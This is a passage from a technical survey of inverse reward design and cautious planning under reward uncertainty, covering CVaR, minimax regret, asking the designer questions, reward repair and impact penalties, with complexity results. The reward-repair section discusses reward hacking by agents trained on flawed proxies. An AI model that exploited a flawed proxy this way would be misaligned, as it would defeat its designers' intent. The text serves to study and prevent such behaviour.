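Wang and Zhou analyse how pessimistic CVaR makes an agent that is unsure how its environment behaves. The agent underestimates the value of a policy, and does so by more when CVaR averages over a smaller share of the worst cases. The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so four times the data halves it. It takes this simple form because the posterior approaches a bell curve, for which CVaR is the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations, about 1.3 for the worst 25%, 2.1 for the worst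 5% and 2.7 for the worst 1%. In that case, CVaR and a penalty on the standard deviation are equivalent. They differ when the posterior is lopsided, as it is for the two routes.

More proxy rewards do not reduce caution about terrain that was absent from training, because proxies written for maps without that terrain leave the posterior over its reward equal to the prior.

### Uncertainty about the reward and chance in the environment

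*Epistemic* uncertainty is the agent's uncertainty about the true reward, and *aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes of its actions. Suppose a familiar path has a 10% chance on each trip of an accident that loses 10 units of reward, and an unfamiliar terrain has a 10% posterior probability of losing 10 units on every crossing. For a single trip, the possible losses and their probabilities are the same. Over many trips, losses due to chance average out, but losses from a wrong guess about the reward do not.

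The order of calculation determines whether a risk measure distinguishes the path from the terrain. BROIL first averages over chance to get the expected return under each sampled reward, then applies CVaR across the samples. Over the worst 10% of samples, CVaR is −1 for the path and −10 for the terrain. If the agent instead applied CVaR to the returns of individual trips, both would score −10. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis can likewise apply their exponential utility either to the expected return under each model or to the return itself.

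Risk aversion gives little protection if it covers random variation between trajectories but not uncertainty about the reward. Javed and colleagues' litter experiment included RAIL, an imitation method that applies CVaR to that variation but learns a single reward. RAIL collected 1.1 pieces of litter, fewer than any other method, and spent 2.2 steps per episode in the forbidden area.

Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return to cover both kinds of risk at once: having a harmful model and having bad luck within it. Their agent is unsure how its environment responds, not what its designer wants. They prove that the adversary's limit then applies to the product of the two increases in probability. With the worst 5%, the limit is a factor of 20, so the adversary could make a harmful model four times as likely and an unlucky sequence of events within that model five times as likely.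 Covering both risks suits an agent for which a single accident is final, such as a robot that lava would destroy on its first crossing, because good luck on later trips can't help it.

The agent's own random choices count as chance too. The planner that took the short route 42% of the time lowered its largest *expected* regret to 5.8, but it takes only one route on any given trip, so its regret on that trip can still be 14.

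### Who should choose the measure

If the true reward expressed everything the designer wants, including her attitude to risk, the plan with the highest mean reward would be the right one. There are two good reasons to use another risk measure. First, a linear reward may understate how bad a large loss is. A ruined robot is worse than twenty slightly late ones, even if the reward weights make them equal. Second, the posterior may be unreliable, because its probabilities for unseen terrain come entirely from the prior.

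CVaR suits the second reason well because the share of worst cases it averages has a meaning people can debate. Someone who thinks the prior could understate a danger by a factor of two should use the worst 50%, and someone who thinks it could be off by a factor of twenty should use the worst 5%. The coefficient on variance and the number of samples have no such interpretation.

The agent cannot determine by itself how cautious to be. The observation model assumes that the designer picks a proxy by its expected true reward, so the proxy carries no information about her attitude to risk. Brown and colleagues let the user choose the level of caution to suit the application. A car that detects an unknown object on the road should treat it as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner that finds an unfamiliar floor pattern can be less cautious. Wang and Zhou likewise treat the risk measure as expressing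 the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

The person responsible for the robot's use in the new environment should choose the level of caution and should consult the people an accident would hurt. The designer may gain from a faster route while someone else bears the risk. Choosing among plans is also better than choosing among values of λ, since a λ of 0.5 can mean full caution on one map and very little on another. A planner can compute routes for a range of λ values and show the person where the route changes and what they would give up with each change.

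Published experiments give little guidance on which value of λ to choose. Javed and colleagues report results at λ = 0.8 for litter collection, 0.15 for the robot arm and 0.3 for Boxing. They chose the values for litter collection and Boxing because those performed best in testing, but a designer cannot run such tests for an environment that nobody has foreseen.

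## Excessive caution and asking the designer

A worst-case planner avoids unfamiliar things that are good as readily as those that are bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, noting that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

Suppose the best candidate weight for the unseen terrain in the two-route example rises from +4 to +400. The short route is now worth 406, 5 or −14, and its expected value rises from 2.2 to 81.4. Its lowest value is still −14, so the agent still takes the long route, which is worth 0. CVaR over the worst 50% is also unchanged, at −2.6. With a blend of the mean and CVaR over the worst 20%, the short route now wins once the weight on the mean exceeds 0.15, down from 0.86.

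The agent does not become less cautious with experience. It computes the posterior once, from the proxy, and never observes the true reward, so even crossing the terrain would not tell it whether the designer minds. If the terrain is no worse than dirt, the agent gives up 5 points on every trip.

When every route to the target crosses unfamiliar terrain, the agent may abandon its task. Without the long route, it would compare −14 for the short route with 0 for staying put, and it would never set off. Liampas observed this *blindness to success* in strongly cautious planners. Liampas also describes a more extreme possibility, that a planner with a heavy penalty on variance takes a harmful action because its result is certain. With a coefficient of 100, the original short route scores about −6,934, so the agent would choose a certain loss of 1,000 instead. A planner that uses the minimum would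 reject that loss but would still stay put.

In Liampas's experiments, the cautious planner's shortfall disappeared abruptly once the agent was almost sure of the true reward. This suggests reducing the agent's uncertainty rather than adjusting the planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect that using the posterior to choose follow-up questions for the designer will be key.

### Choosing between second-best options

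Mindermann and colleagues developed this idea into *active inverse reward design*. The agent repeatedly offers the designer a small set of candidate reward functions, and she picks the one that produces the best behaviour in the training environment. The agent then updates its posterior with the usual formula, treating the offered set as all the proxies she could have written.

In one example, an agent books flights for Alice. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. With a reward based only on price, the agent books a $6 flight with a layover. After Alice adds a penalty for stops, the agent books the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks the reward is finished. But she forgot to penalise red-eyes, and the agent later books one because it is cheaper.

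Ordinary inverse reward design cannot determine whether Alice minds red-eyes, because the $7 flight is her best option in training either way. An active agent can ask her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One selects the $6 flight, which is a red-eye, and the other selects an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither, but she prefers the $8 flight, which shows that she would pay to avoid a red-eye.

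For example, suppose the two flights have the same number of stops, β is 1, and the agent considers a $3 red-eye penalty and no penalty equally likely. With the penalty, the $8 flight is better by 1, and Alice picks it with probability 0.73. Without the penalty, it is worse by 2, and she picks it with probability 0.12. If she picks the $8 flight, the agent's probability that the penalty exists rises from 0.5 to 0.86.

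Comparisons between poor options can reveal much more than a single choice of the best one. If a perfectly rational designer picks the best of five proxies, her choice has five possible outcomes. Asking her to compare the proxies in pairs can reveal her whole ranking, which has 120 possibilities.

The agent chooses the question with the highest *expected information gain*. This is its uncertainty about the answer, minus the average uncertainty it would still have if it knew the true reward. The subtraction screens out questions whose answers are unpredictable only because the designer is nearly indifferent. The flight question gains about 0.3 of the one bit needed to resolve the agent's uncertainty. Checking every set of candidates would take too long, so the agent builds the set one reward function at a time, adding whichever raises the gain most. This method did as well as a search over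 10,000 random sets.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In flight shopping, the agent chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In navigation, it moved around a 10×10 grid with walls and 20 objects, approaching hot objects and avoiding cold ones. The agent asked up to 20 questions about one training environment and then planned in 100 new ones.

Large sets of candidates did better on the first question, because they quickly reveal the best behaviour in training. But small sets, even randomly chosen ones, led to lower regret than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing the questions for information gain improved the results further, and the agent often recovered the true reward completely. It also worked well to have the designer set the weight of a single feature while the agent fixed the others.

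These tests favoured the method because the agent's assumptions about the designer were exactly right. A program simulated her using the same formula and β as the agent's observation model. The agent also planned with the posterior mean, which ignores risk. The results show that a few good questions can sharpen a posterior, but not how many a cautious robot would need before it went for the gold.

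### Asking about terrain that training lacked

An agent cannot learn the weight of lava from the designer's answers about an environment without lava, just as it cannot learn it from a single proxy reward designed for that environment. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new environments to ask about.

He and Dragan do something close to this. Their agent searches a large collection of environments for the one where a new proxy would be most informative, and the designer revises her proxy to work there. They tested the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car merging into another lane. After four rounds, the rewards designed with this method caused fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the track, than rewards designed on random environments or on those that looked hardest. Some of the most useful environments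 looked easy, such as a road with only two other vehicles, where the current reward made the car crash.

This is better evidence than simulated answers, but the collection of environments must already include the unexpected situation. He and Dragan warn that the robot can still fail in unanticipated ways if deployment differs drastically from the environments used in development. An engineer who never thought of lava would probably leave it out of the simulator too.

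Liampas instead uses the environments the robot encounters in deployment. The robot plans cautiously in each new environment and stores these environments until it has a batch. It then finds the question with the highest information gain across the batch, and the designer answers that question separately for each environment. When Liampas tried a single answer for the whole batch, the posterior did not converge on one reward. The updated posterior carries over to the next batch.

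Liampas tested this on six batches of five maps, with two questions per batch. Each batch introduced features absent from the earlier ones. The agent reached optimal performance after about 40 inferences, each based on one answer about one map, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. While the agent was still very unsure, the cautious planner's returns varied almost half as much as those of a planner using the mean.

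The figure of 40 is hard to interpret. Forty inferences cover only four of the six batches, so the agent apparently performed optimally before the last new features appeared. Perhaps those features mattered little on the test maps. The answers were again simulated, and Liampas points out that a real person would struggle to judge a reward function by its weights.

Worst-case planning still has a sensible role in this procedure. The robot must survive its first encounter with lava before it can ask the designer about it, and caution protects the robot until the designer answers. Larger batches make each question more informative, but the robot then spends longer avoiding terrain that may be harmless.

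### Repairing a proxy with preferences

A more recent approach keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction to it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their version *Preference-Based Reward Repair*. The repaired reward is

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

where g is a neural network that assigns a correction to each step the agent can take. In each round, the agent trains a policy on the current repaired reward. It samples k trajectories from that policy and k from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A person compares all k² pairs, and the agent refits g to every comparison so far.

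Many corrections could fit the comparisons, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties that favour small, targeted changes. One keeps g near zero on pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly. The other keeps g near zero on the preferred trajectory in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, so the agent fixes the ranking mainly by lowering the reward of the worse trajectory. This suits proxies that give some bad behaviour too much reward, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual cause of reward hacking.

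They tested the method on four simulated tasks with flawed proxies.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Visiting a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed, so automated cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment before health | 1,521 |
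| Pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out the political cost of restrictions | 6,241 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better policies than every alternative on three of the tasks and matched the best alternative on traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and the method of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which also adds a learned correction to a prior reward. On the tomato grid, that method's agent kept heading for the sprinkler, so it learned from the comparisons only to value the tomatoes along the way. Comparing against a reference policy avoids this problem. Even a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the usual one.

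Two rounds of the lockdown task require 12,482 comparisons. At ten seconds each, that is about 35 hours, and judging a whole lockdown policy would probably take longer than ten seconds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated all the answers from the true reward because collecting them from experts would have been too expensive. On the tomato grid, performance fell when they doubled the noise, so that a judgement that had been right 90% of the time was right only 75% of the time. The method also failed to reach near-optimal performance there when the starting reward was a random network with no information about the task.

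Reward repair can start from a proxy that fails even in the environment it was written for, whereas inverse reward design assumes that the proxy works well there. But repair produces a single corrected reward instead of a posterior, so the agent cannot measure its uncertainty about the reward. The training policy also has to carry out the bad behaviour before anyone can object. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a robot in the field needs other protection the first time it encounters lava.

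### When a question is worth its cost

*Value of Information* (2026) gives a rule for deciding whether to ask the designer. The agent compares the expected value of its best plan after hearing the answer with the value of its best plan now, and asks only if the gain exceeds the value lost by asking.

In the original two-route example, an agent that knew u would take the short route if u were +4 or −1 and the long route if u were −20. Its expected value would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 5 points per trip. An agent planning for the mean already expects 2.2, so it would gain 2.8 points per trip from learning u. The cautious agent takes the long route for 0, so it would gain 5. If a question deducts 20 points, the cautious agent should not ask for a single trip, but asking gives a net expected gain over five or more trips.

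An agent that used worst-case planning to decide whether to ask the designer would never ask. The worst answer is that the terrain is lava, in which case the agent takes the long route anyway and has lost reward by asking. The decision to ask therefore needs another criterion, such as expected value or regret. The long route's largest regret is 10, and a full answer removes it, so an agent minimising its largest regret on a single trip would give up as much as 10 in reward to get one. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared worst-case policies with policies that minimise the largest regret, for an agent that asks about its reward. The regret-minimising policies came much closer to the best plan for the true reward.

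The calculated value of a question also depends on the prior. If the agent's prior left out −20, the short route would be better under every remaining candidate, so the question would appear worthless and the agent would cross the lava without asking.

A rule based on familiarity avoids this problem. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts normally in states close to ones it has asked about before, and asks for help elsewhere. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study what such an agent can guarantee when some mistakes are irreparable. They assume that a mentor's advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Even so, they prove that in general an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour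 comes from a sufficiently simple class, the rate of questions can fall to zero while the agent becomes nearly as safe as the mentor. For example, a robot could stop asking after meeting lava, mud and ice a few times each, unless it kept meeting something new.

The agent can ask fewer questions by asking only about things that affect its plan. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider an agent that cannot finish its task using only side effects it knows to be safe. It asks about as few other side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. In the two-route example, if the robot also had an all-dirt route as good as the short one, it would not need to ask about the unseen terrain.

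The robot could also act first and accept correction afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of doing this with that of asking first. Acting first makes sense where a mistake does little harm, but not where there is lava, which would destroy the robot before the designer could correct it.

Delay matters most when the agent has nothing useful to do in the meantime. If the robot must wait at the junction and loses 1 point per step, a wait of more than five steps loses more than the 5 points it expects to gain on that trip. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can search for an answer itself while it waits for a person. When submitting a question carries only a small penalty, the best policy is to ask at once and keep searching. The cautious robot can likewise send its question and set off on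 the long route, so if the reply is slow, it misses only the shortcuts it could have taken in the meantime.

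## The cost of the posterior and of the cautious plan

An agent that uses inverse reward design needs computing time for two jobs. It infers the reward posterior once for each proxy, usually before deployment, and it computes a cautious plan in every new environment.

### Planning problems inside the inference

The slow part of inference is computing the likelihood's normalising constant, a sum over proxy rewards that requires solving a planning problem for each proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the likelihood as *doubly intractable*. Like most Bayesian posteriors, the posterior also has a normalising constant that is hard to compute, in this case a sum over all the candidate rewards. Sampling methods avoid computing that constant by comparing candidates two at a time, so that it cancels. The sum over proxies differs from one candidate to the next and doesn't cancel, so the agent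 has to approximate it at every step of a sampling method that is itself approximate.

If there are four terrain features and the designer can assign each feature one of five weights, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible proxies. The sampling method tries 10,000 candidates for the true reward, with weights that can take any value.

| Method | Planning problems |
|---|---|
| All 625 proxies, solved afresh for each candidate | 6,250,000 |
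| All 625 proxies, solved once and stored | 625 |
| 100 sampled proxies, plus each candidate's own best behaviour | 10,101 |
| Maximum-entropy constant | 10,001 |
| A question that offers five proxies | 5 |

Storing a proxy's feature counts from training helps so much because they don't depend on the candidate. Scoring the proxy under a new candidate then takes only four multiplications.

The two approximations look poor here only because the example is small. With ten features there would be 9.8 million proxies, and with the 50 used in Lavaland's harder conditions there would be about 9 × 10³⁴. The 10,101 problems in the third row include one for each of the 100 sampled proxies, one for the designer's own proxy and one for each of the 10,000 candidates, so nearly all the computation comes from the extra term for each candidate's own behaviour. The maximum-entropy constant also needs a separate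 calculation for each candidate, which takes about as long as solving one planning problem.

Mindermann and colleagues reduce the computation the most, by changing what the designer does. When she picks from a handful of proxies, the sum has only a handful of terms. Their agent also draws its questions from a pool of 100 proxies and computes trajectories for the whole pool in advance, so it does no planning while the designer answers. Limiting the pool to 100 loses little because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Building a five-proxy question one proxy at a time takes about 500 evaluations, compared with 75 million for checking every set of five. Questions in which the designer sets the weight of a feature need more computation, but even the slowest settings took only a few seconds per question on one graphics processor.

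These savings let Mindermann and colleagues compute exact posteriors over a million candidate rewards. For the comparison with full inverse reward design, where every candidate was also a proxy the designer could have chosen, they cut the number to 10,000, which still required 10,000 planning problems and 100 million scores. A million candidates would have required a million planning problems and a trillion scores.

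Learning from demonstrations has a similar bottleneck. Brown and colleagues solved a planning problem at each step of their sampler, discarded the first 500 steps and thinned the rest. If they kept one in five, their 2,000 posterior samples required solving 10,500 planning problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest replacing the exact planner with an approximate or learned one, which would reduce the computation per call but not the number of calls.

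### The minimum as a linear program

Once the samples are drawn, taking the per-step minimum adds almost no computation. On a 50-by-50 grid with 100 samples and four features, finding the lowest reward for each cell takes a million multiplications. The agent then solves one ordinary planning problem.

A single minimum for the whole plan needs a different method. The unknowns are the *state-action frequencies* x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Later visits count for less, by a discount factor γ slightly below 1 for each step. Grand-Clément writes the problem as a linear program, which in the notation of inverse reward design is:

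maximise t, subject to

- t ≤ Σ x(s, a) wᵢ · φ(s), for every posterior sample i
- Σₐ x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a), for every state s′
- x(s, a) ≥ 0

The first line keeps t at or below the plan's value under every sample, so maximising t maximises the lowest of those values. The second line requires the agent to enter each state as often as it acts there. Here p₀ is the starting probabilities and P is the transition probabilities. The agent recovers its policy by dividing each x(s, a) by the total over all actions in state s.

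On the 50-by-50 grid with four moves, the program has 10,001 unknowns and 2,500 equations. Each additional posterior sample adds one inequality. Subtracting the training feature counts as a reference point only changes a constant in each inequality. The reference point based on the other available trajectories takes more computation, because the agent must calculate it separately for every sample in every new environment.

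The program may return a policy that randomises. Suppose one route crosses a cell of terrain A and another crosses a cell of terrain B. One sample gives A a weight of −10 and B a weight of +2, and the other sample swaps these weights. Either route alone has a worst case of −10. Choosing between the routes with equal probability has an expected value of −4 under both samples, so the program returns that policy.

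Insisting on one fixed route makes the problem much harder. For example, a road might have a series of forks, where one branch of fork j has nⱼ units of feature A and the other has nⱼ units of feature B. Suppose there are two samples, one penalising only A and the other only B. The worst case is then least bad when the route contains equal amounts of A and B, which is possible only if the numbers nⱼ divide into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether they do is the partition problem, which is *NP-hard*. No known method solves every case in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The linear program avoids this difficulty by allowing fractions of a route.

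Grand-Clément points out that, unlike in ordinary planning, the best policy under a single minimum for the whole plan can also depend on where the agent starts. A robot that is pushed off course and replans may therefore abandon its original compromise. Under the per-step minimum, one policy is best from every state.

An agent in inverse reward design never observes the true reward, so it loses nothing by choosing its actions from the current state alone. If it could see the rewards it earned, remembering the past would help, since one visit to A might reveal which sample was right.

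### CVaR, VaR and regret

CVaR, the average over a stated worst share of cases, also fits into a linear program. For a share q, it equals the highest value over all thresholds σ of

σ − (1/q) × (average shortfall below σ)

In the two-route example, a threshold of 5 gives the short route's CVaR over the worst 50%. Only the outcome of −14 falls below that threshold, by 19, so the result is 5 − 2 × (0.2 × 19) = −2.6, the same CVaR as before. Thresholds of 0 and 10 both give a lower value, −5.6. The linear program treats the threshold σ as one more unknown and adds an unknown for each sample's shortfall. Blending in the mean adds no more unknowns. Replacing CVaR with an exponential utility turns the linear program into a convex one, which Brown and colleagues say is still tractable.

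They solved the program for a 60-by-60 grid (3,600 states) in an average of 119 seconds on a laptop, and report that problems with thousands of states take a few hundred seconds at most. For comparison, they cite a CVaR method for handling randomness in the environment that took two hours on a grid of similar size. The 119 seconds don't include computing the posterior, which may take longer.

VaR looks simpler than CVaR but is harder to optimise. To maximise the VaR for the worst 10% of 100 samples, the agent must decide which ten samples to ignore, and there are 17 trillion ways to choose them. For any one choice, a linear program finds the best plan. Brown and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard in general. (The difficulty disappears if the posterior is a bell curve.)

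*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites a proof that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard when the candidate rewards fill a region bounded by linear inequalities. This result doesn't apply to a finite list of posterior samples. The agent can solve one planning problem per sample to find the best achievable value, then use a single linear program to find the plan that minimises the largest shortfall from those values.

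When the possible rewards form a continuous region, a plan's largest regret is harder to find than its lowest value. A fixed plan's value is linear in the reward, so a linear program can find the reward that minimizes it. Its regret also includes the value of the best alternative plan, and which plan is best depends on the reward. The largest regret still occurs at a corner of the region, but the agent may have to check every corner to find it. If each weight has its own upper and lower limit, four weights give 16 corners and 50 give about 10¹⁵.

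Oh and Kim search through policies instead of corners. Their method divides the region into patches, each with its own optimal policy, and moves between neighbouring patches until it has found them all. It was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of these policies, which can be enormous.

In the most recent work, *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) consider only deterministic policies. They prove that minimising the largest regret is then NP-hard even for a finite list of environments, which may differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves per cell has about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies. Their algorithm, KAPS, fixes the actions state by state and discards any partial policy whose regret is already certain to exceed the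 best found so far. Its policies are as good as those from existing methods, and it proves much more often that they are optimal.

Lutz and colleagues also let the agent prepare several policies and pick one after learning which environment it is in. On every benchmark, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one. This approach would suit a robot that can question its designer just before it sets off. In the two-route example, preparing both routes brings the robot's regret to zero whatever she answers.

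### Two algorithms that reuse an ordinary planner

The linear program for the minimum needs a finite list of rewards. Huang and colleagues instead consider every reward under which an expert's behaviour is within a set margin of optimal, which gives infinitely many inequalities.

The exact method generates inequalities only as needed, using a *separation oracle*. Given a point, this routine either confirms that the point is in a set or returns an inequality that the point violates but every member of the set satisfies. To test a candidate reward, the oracle runs an ordinary planner on it. If the planner's policy beats the expert by more than the margin, the candidate fails, and the oracle gets the inequality by comparing the two policies. Another oracle, built from the same planner, checks whether any policy could produce given feature counts.

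The *ellipsoid method* then searches for the best plan. It encloses the solution in an ellipsoid, tests the centre and uses each inequality the centre violates to cut away part of the volume. Huang and colleagues prove that the whole procedure takes polynomial time if the planner does. But it runs one ellipsoid search inside another, and they consider it too slow for practical use.

Their practical method, *follow the perturbed leader*, treats the problem as a repeated game. In each round, the agent finds the best policy for the sum of all the rewards its opponent has chosen so far, plus some random noise. The opponent chooses the reward that is worst for the sum of the agent's past feature counts, also with noise. After T rounds, the agent's answer is to pick one of its T policies at random. With k features, and with probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the worst case of that answer falls short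 of the best possible by no more than

k² (6 + 4√ln(1/ξ)) / √T

The guaranteed error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. On a 50-by-50 grid with 25 features, the method appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 3,324 seconds on a desktop computer. With ξ at 0.05, the guaranteed error for that run is 448, but no plan could be worth more than 20 if each cell has one active feature and a weight of at most 1. Reducing the guaranteed error to 1 would take 65 million rounds, so the evidence that the method works in practice comes from the experiments.

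Huang and colleagues' method would need less computation with a reward posterior. Their opponent has to call the planner many times per round to check which rewards are consistent with the expert. With a list of posterior samples, the opponent only has to find the sample with the lowest total reward, which leaves one planning problem per round. The guarantee extends to approximately optimal planners, so the method can be used where the state-action program would be too large to write down.

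### Why uncertain dynamics are harder

All these methods assume that the agent knows how its environment responds. The state-action frequencies of a fixed policy then do not depend on the reward, and the expected total reward is a sum of rewards weighted by those frequencies. Doubling the weight of lava therefore doubles the expected loss from lava. Changes in transition probabilities do not scale this way, because probabilities along a path multiply. For example, doubling a 5% chance of slipping into lava at each of ten steps raises the chance of at least one slip from 40% to only 65%.

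When the transition probabilities are uncertain and can vary together in arbitrary ways, finding the worst case for even one fixed policy is NP-hard, and the best policy may need memory. Grand-Clément's introduction, from November 2026, also reports that when an agent is unsure of both rewards and dynamics, evaluating a policy is NP-hard if the reward depends on the next state, even if the worst case at each state is independent of the others. (OpenAI's ChatGPT found the proof.) The rewards in inverse reward design depend only on the current state, so this obstacle does not arise. But Grand-Clément's efficient method for handling both uncertainties still requires a separate worst case for each state, so a robot that is also unsure of the dynamics would have to treat the rewards of different lava cells as unrelated.

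### Limiting the number of bad surprises

Mannor and colleagues soften the per-step minimum by allowing at most D deviations from the best estimate. In one version, deviations occur as the trip unfolds and the agent notices each one. The planner works backwards from the last step and keeps track of d, the number of deviations still to come:

v(s, d) = maxₐ min{ r̄ + E[v(s′, d)], r_low + E[v(s′, d − 1)] }

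Here v(s, d) is the value from state s onwards, r̄ is the estimated reward, and r_low is the lowest possible reward. When d is zero, only the first term applies. Setting D to zero gives ordinary planning with the estimated rewards, and setting it to the number of steps gives the per-step minimum. Setting D to three makes the table of values four times as large as in ordinary planning.

Mannor and colleagues give a formula for choosing D, the maximum number of deviations the plan allows for, when deviations are independent. For 100 steps that each have a 5% chance of deviating, setting D to 11 covers the actual number of deviations with at least 95% probability. They also simulated a shop that restocks every day for 100 days and sometimes faces a rush of customers. With D close to the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as one that knew how likely rushes were. Policies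 that planned for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse.

A robot that never observes the true reward can't count deviations as they happen, so the version that fits inverse reward design is the one where the deviating states are fixed in advance and hidden from the robot. Mannor and colleagues prove that this version is NP-hard in general but can be solved in polynomial time when only the rewards are uncertain. For a given plan, the worst case is that rewards deviate in the D states where the plan would lose most.

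Limiting the number of bad terrains instead of bad cells also takes little computation. If at most two of six unseen terrains may be bad, there are 15 pairs to consider. Each pair is one more reward function in the linear program for the minimum, so the limit adds only 15 inequalities.

In the table below, policies may randomise unless otherwise noted, and S, A and N are the numbers of states, actions and posterior samples.

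| Criterion | Problem class | Known running time |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step minimum | Ordinary decision process | Polynomial; one planning problem |
| At most D deviations in T steps, observed as they happen | Backward induction | Proportional to T × D × S × A × (S + M), where M is the work of finding the worst case at one state |
| At most D deviating states, fixed in advance | Convex program if only rewards are uncertain | Polynomial; NP-hard if dynamics are uncertain too |
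| Minimum over N samples for the whole policy | Linear program | Polynomial; S × A + 1 unknowns |
| Minimum over all rewards consistent with an expert | Linear program with infinitely many inequalities | Polynomial by the ellipsoid method; error of order 1/√T after T rounds of the iterative method (3,324 seconds for 2,500 states) |
| CVaR over N samples | Linear program | Polynomial; 119 seconds for 3,600 states |
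| VaR | Non-convex | NP-hard in general |
| Largest regret over N samples | N planning problems and a linear program | Polynomial |
| Largest regret over a continuous region of rewards | Non-convex | NP-hard; Oh and Kim's search for the potentially optimal policies takes time proportional to their number |
| Largest regret over a finite list of environments, without randomising | Combinatorial search | NP-hard; KAPS finds exact answers on some benchmarks |

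## Adding a penalty term instead

A designer can also make an agent cautious without any inference. The agent keeps the proxy reward as written and subtracts a *penalty term*, which grows with how much the agent changes its environment or reduces what can still be achieved there:

reward at each step = proxy reward − ρ × impact

The coefficient ρ sets how much impact counts against the task reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use two examples to explain why they prefer subtracting a penalty to banning irreversible acts. A robot crossing a room can save a little time by walking through a vase, and a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Both acts are irreversible, so a ban would rule out omelettes. With a suitable ρ, the penalty outweighs the time saved but not the large reward for the omelette.

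### Two ways to measure impact

An impact measure needs a *baseline*, which is the state the agent compares the present one with, and a measure of how far apart the two are. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and x runs over all N states. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, which is 0 if the agent can never get from s to x. In the discounted version, it falls as the agent takes longer to reach x. In the undiscounted version, it is the probability of ever reaching x, so the penalty applies only to irreversible changes.

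Suppose a room contains one vase. The vase is intact in half of all states, and breaking it makes those states permanently unreachable, so d is 0.5. If walking around the vase takes two extra steps at −1 each and the penalty applies once, the robot avoids breaking the vase when ρ is above 4. If an omelette is worth 50 and breaking the eggs also makes half of all states unreachable, the robot cooks as long as ρ is below 100.

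A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, so it gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability raises the penalty with each broken vase, but by less each time. After breaking k vases, the robot can reach only the states in which those k are broken, so d is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. This is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and almost 1 for a hundred, so a robot that has broken a few incurs little extra penalty for breaking the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, which could correct this.

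Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. (Hadfield-Menell is also the first author of the inverse reward design paper.) Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent

proxy reward − ρ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward of type i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue other goals. Dividing by the total keeps the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

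The auxiliary rewards need not resemble the true reward. Turner and colleagues set each state's auxiliary reward to a random number between 0 and 1. They reason that an action such as wrecking factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer wants. If the agent avoids such actions, a designer who later corrects the proxy will still have an agent and a factory that can pursue the corrected goal.

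### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues scored each robot from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best possible. In one map, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest path pushes it into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. The robots with no penalty and with the simpler measure both scored 0. Those using relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

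A penalty with the wrong baseline can cause harm that the robot would otherwise avoid. In a second map, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot whose baseline was its starting state took the dish off the belt and scored 0, compared with 0.8 without a penalty. In a third map, the robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so when inaction was the baseline, most penalties led the robot to collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Without a penalty, the robot scored 0.98.

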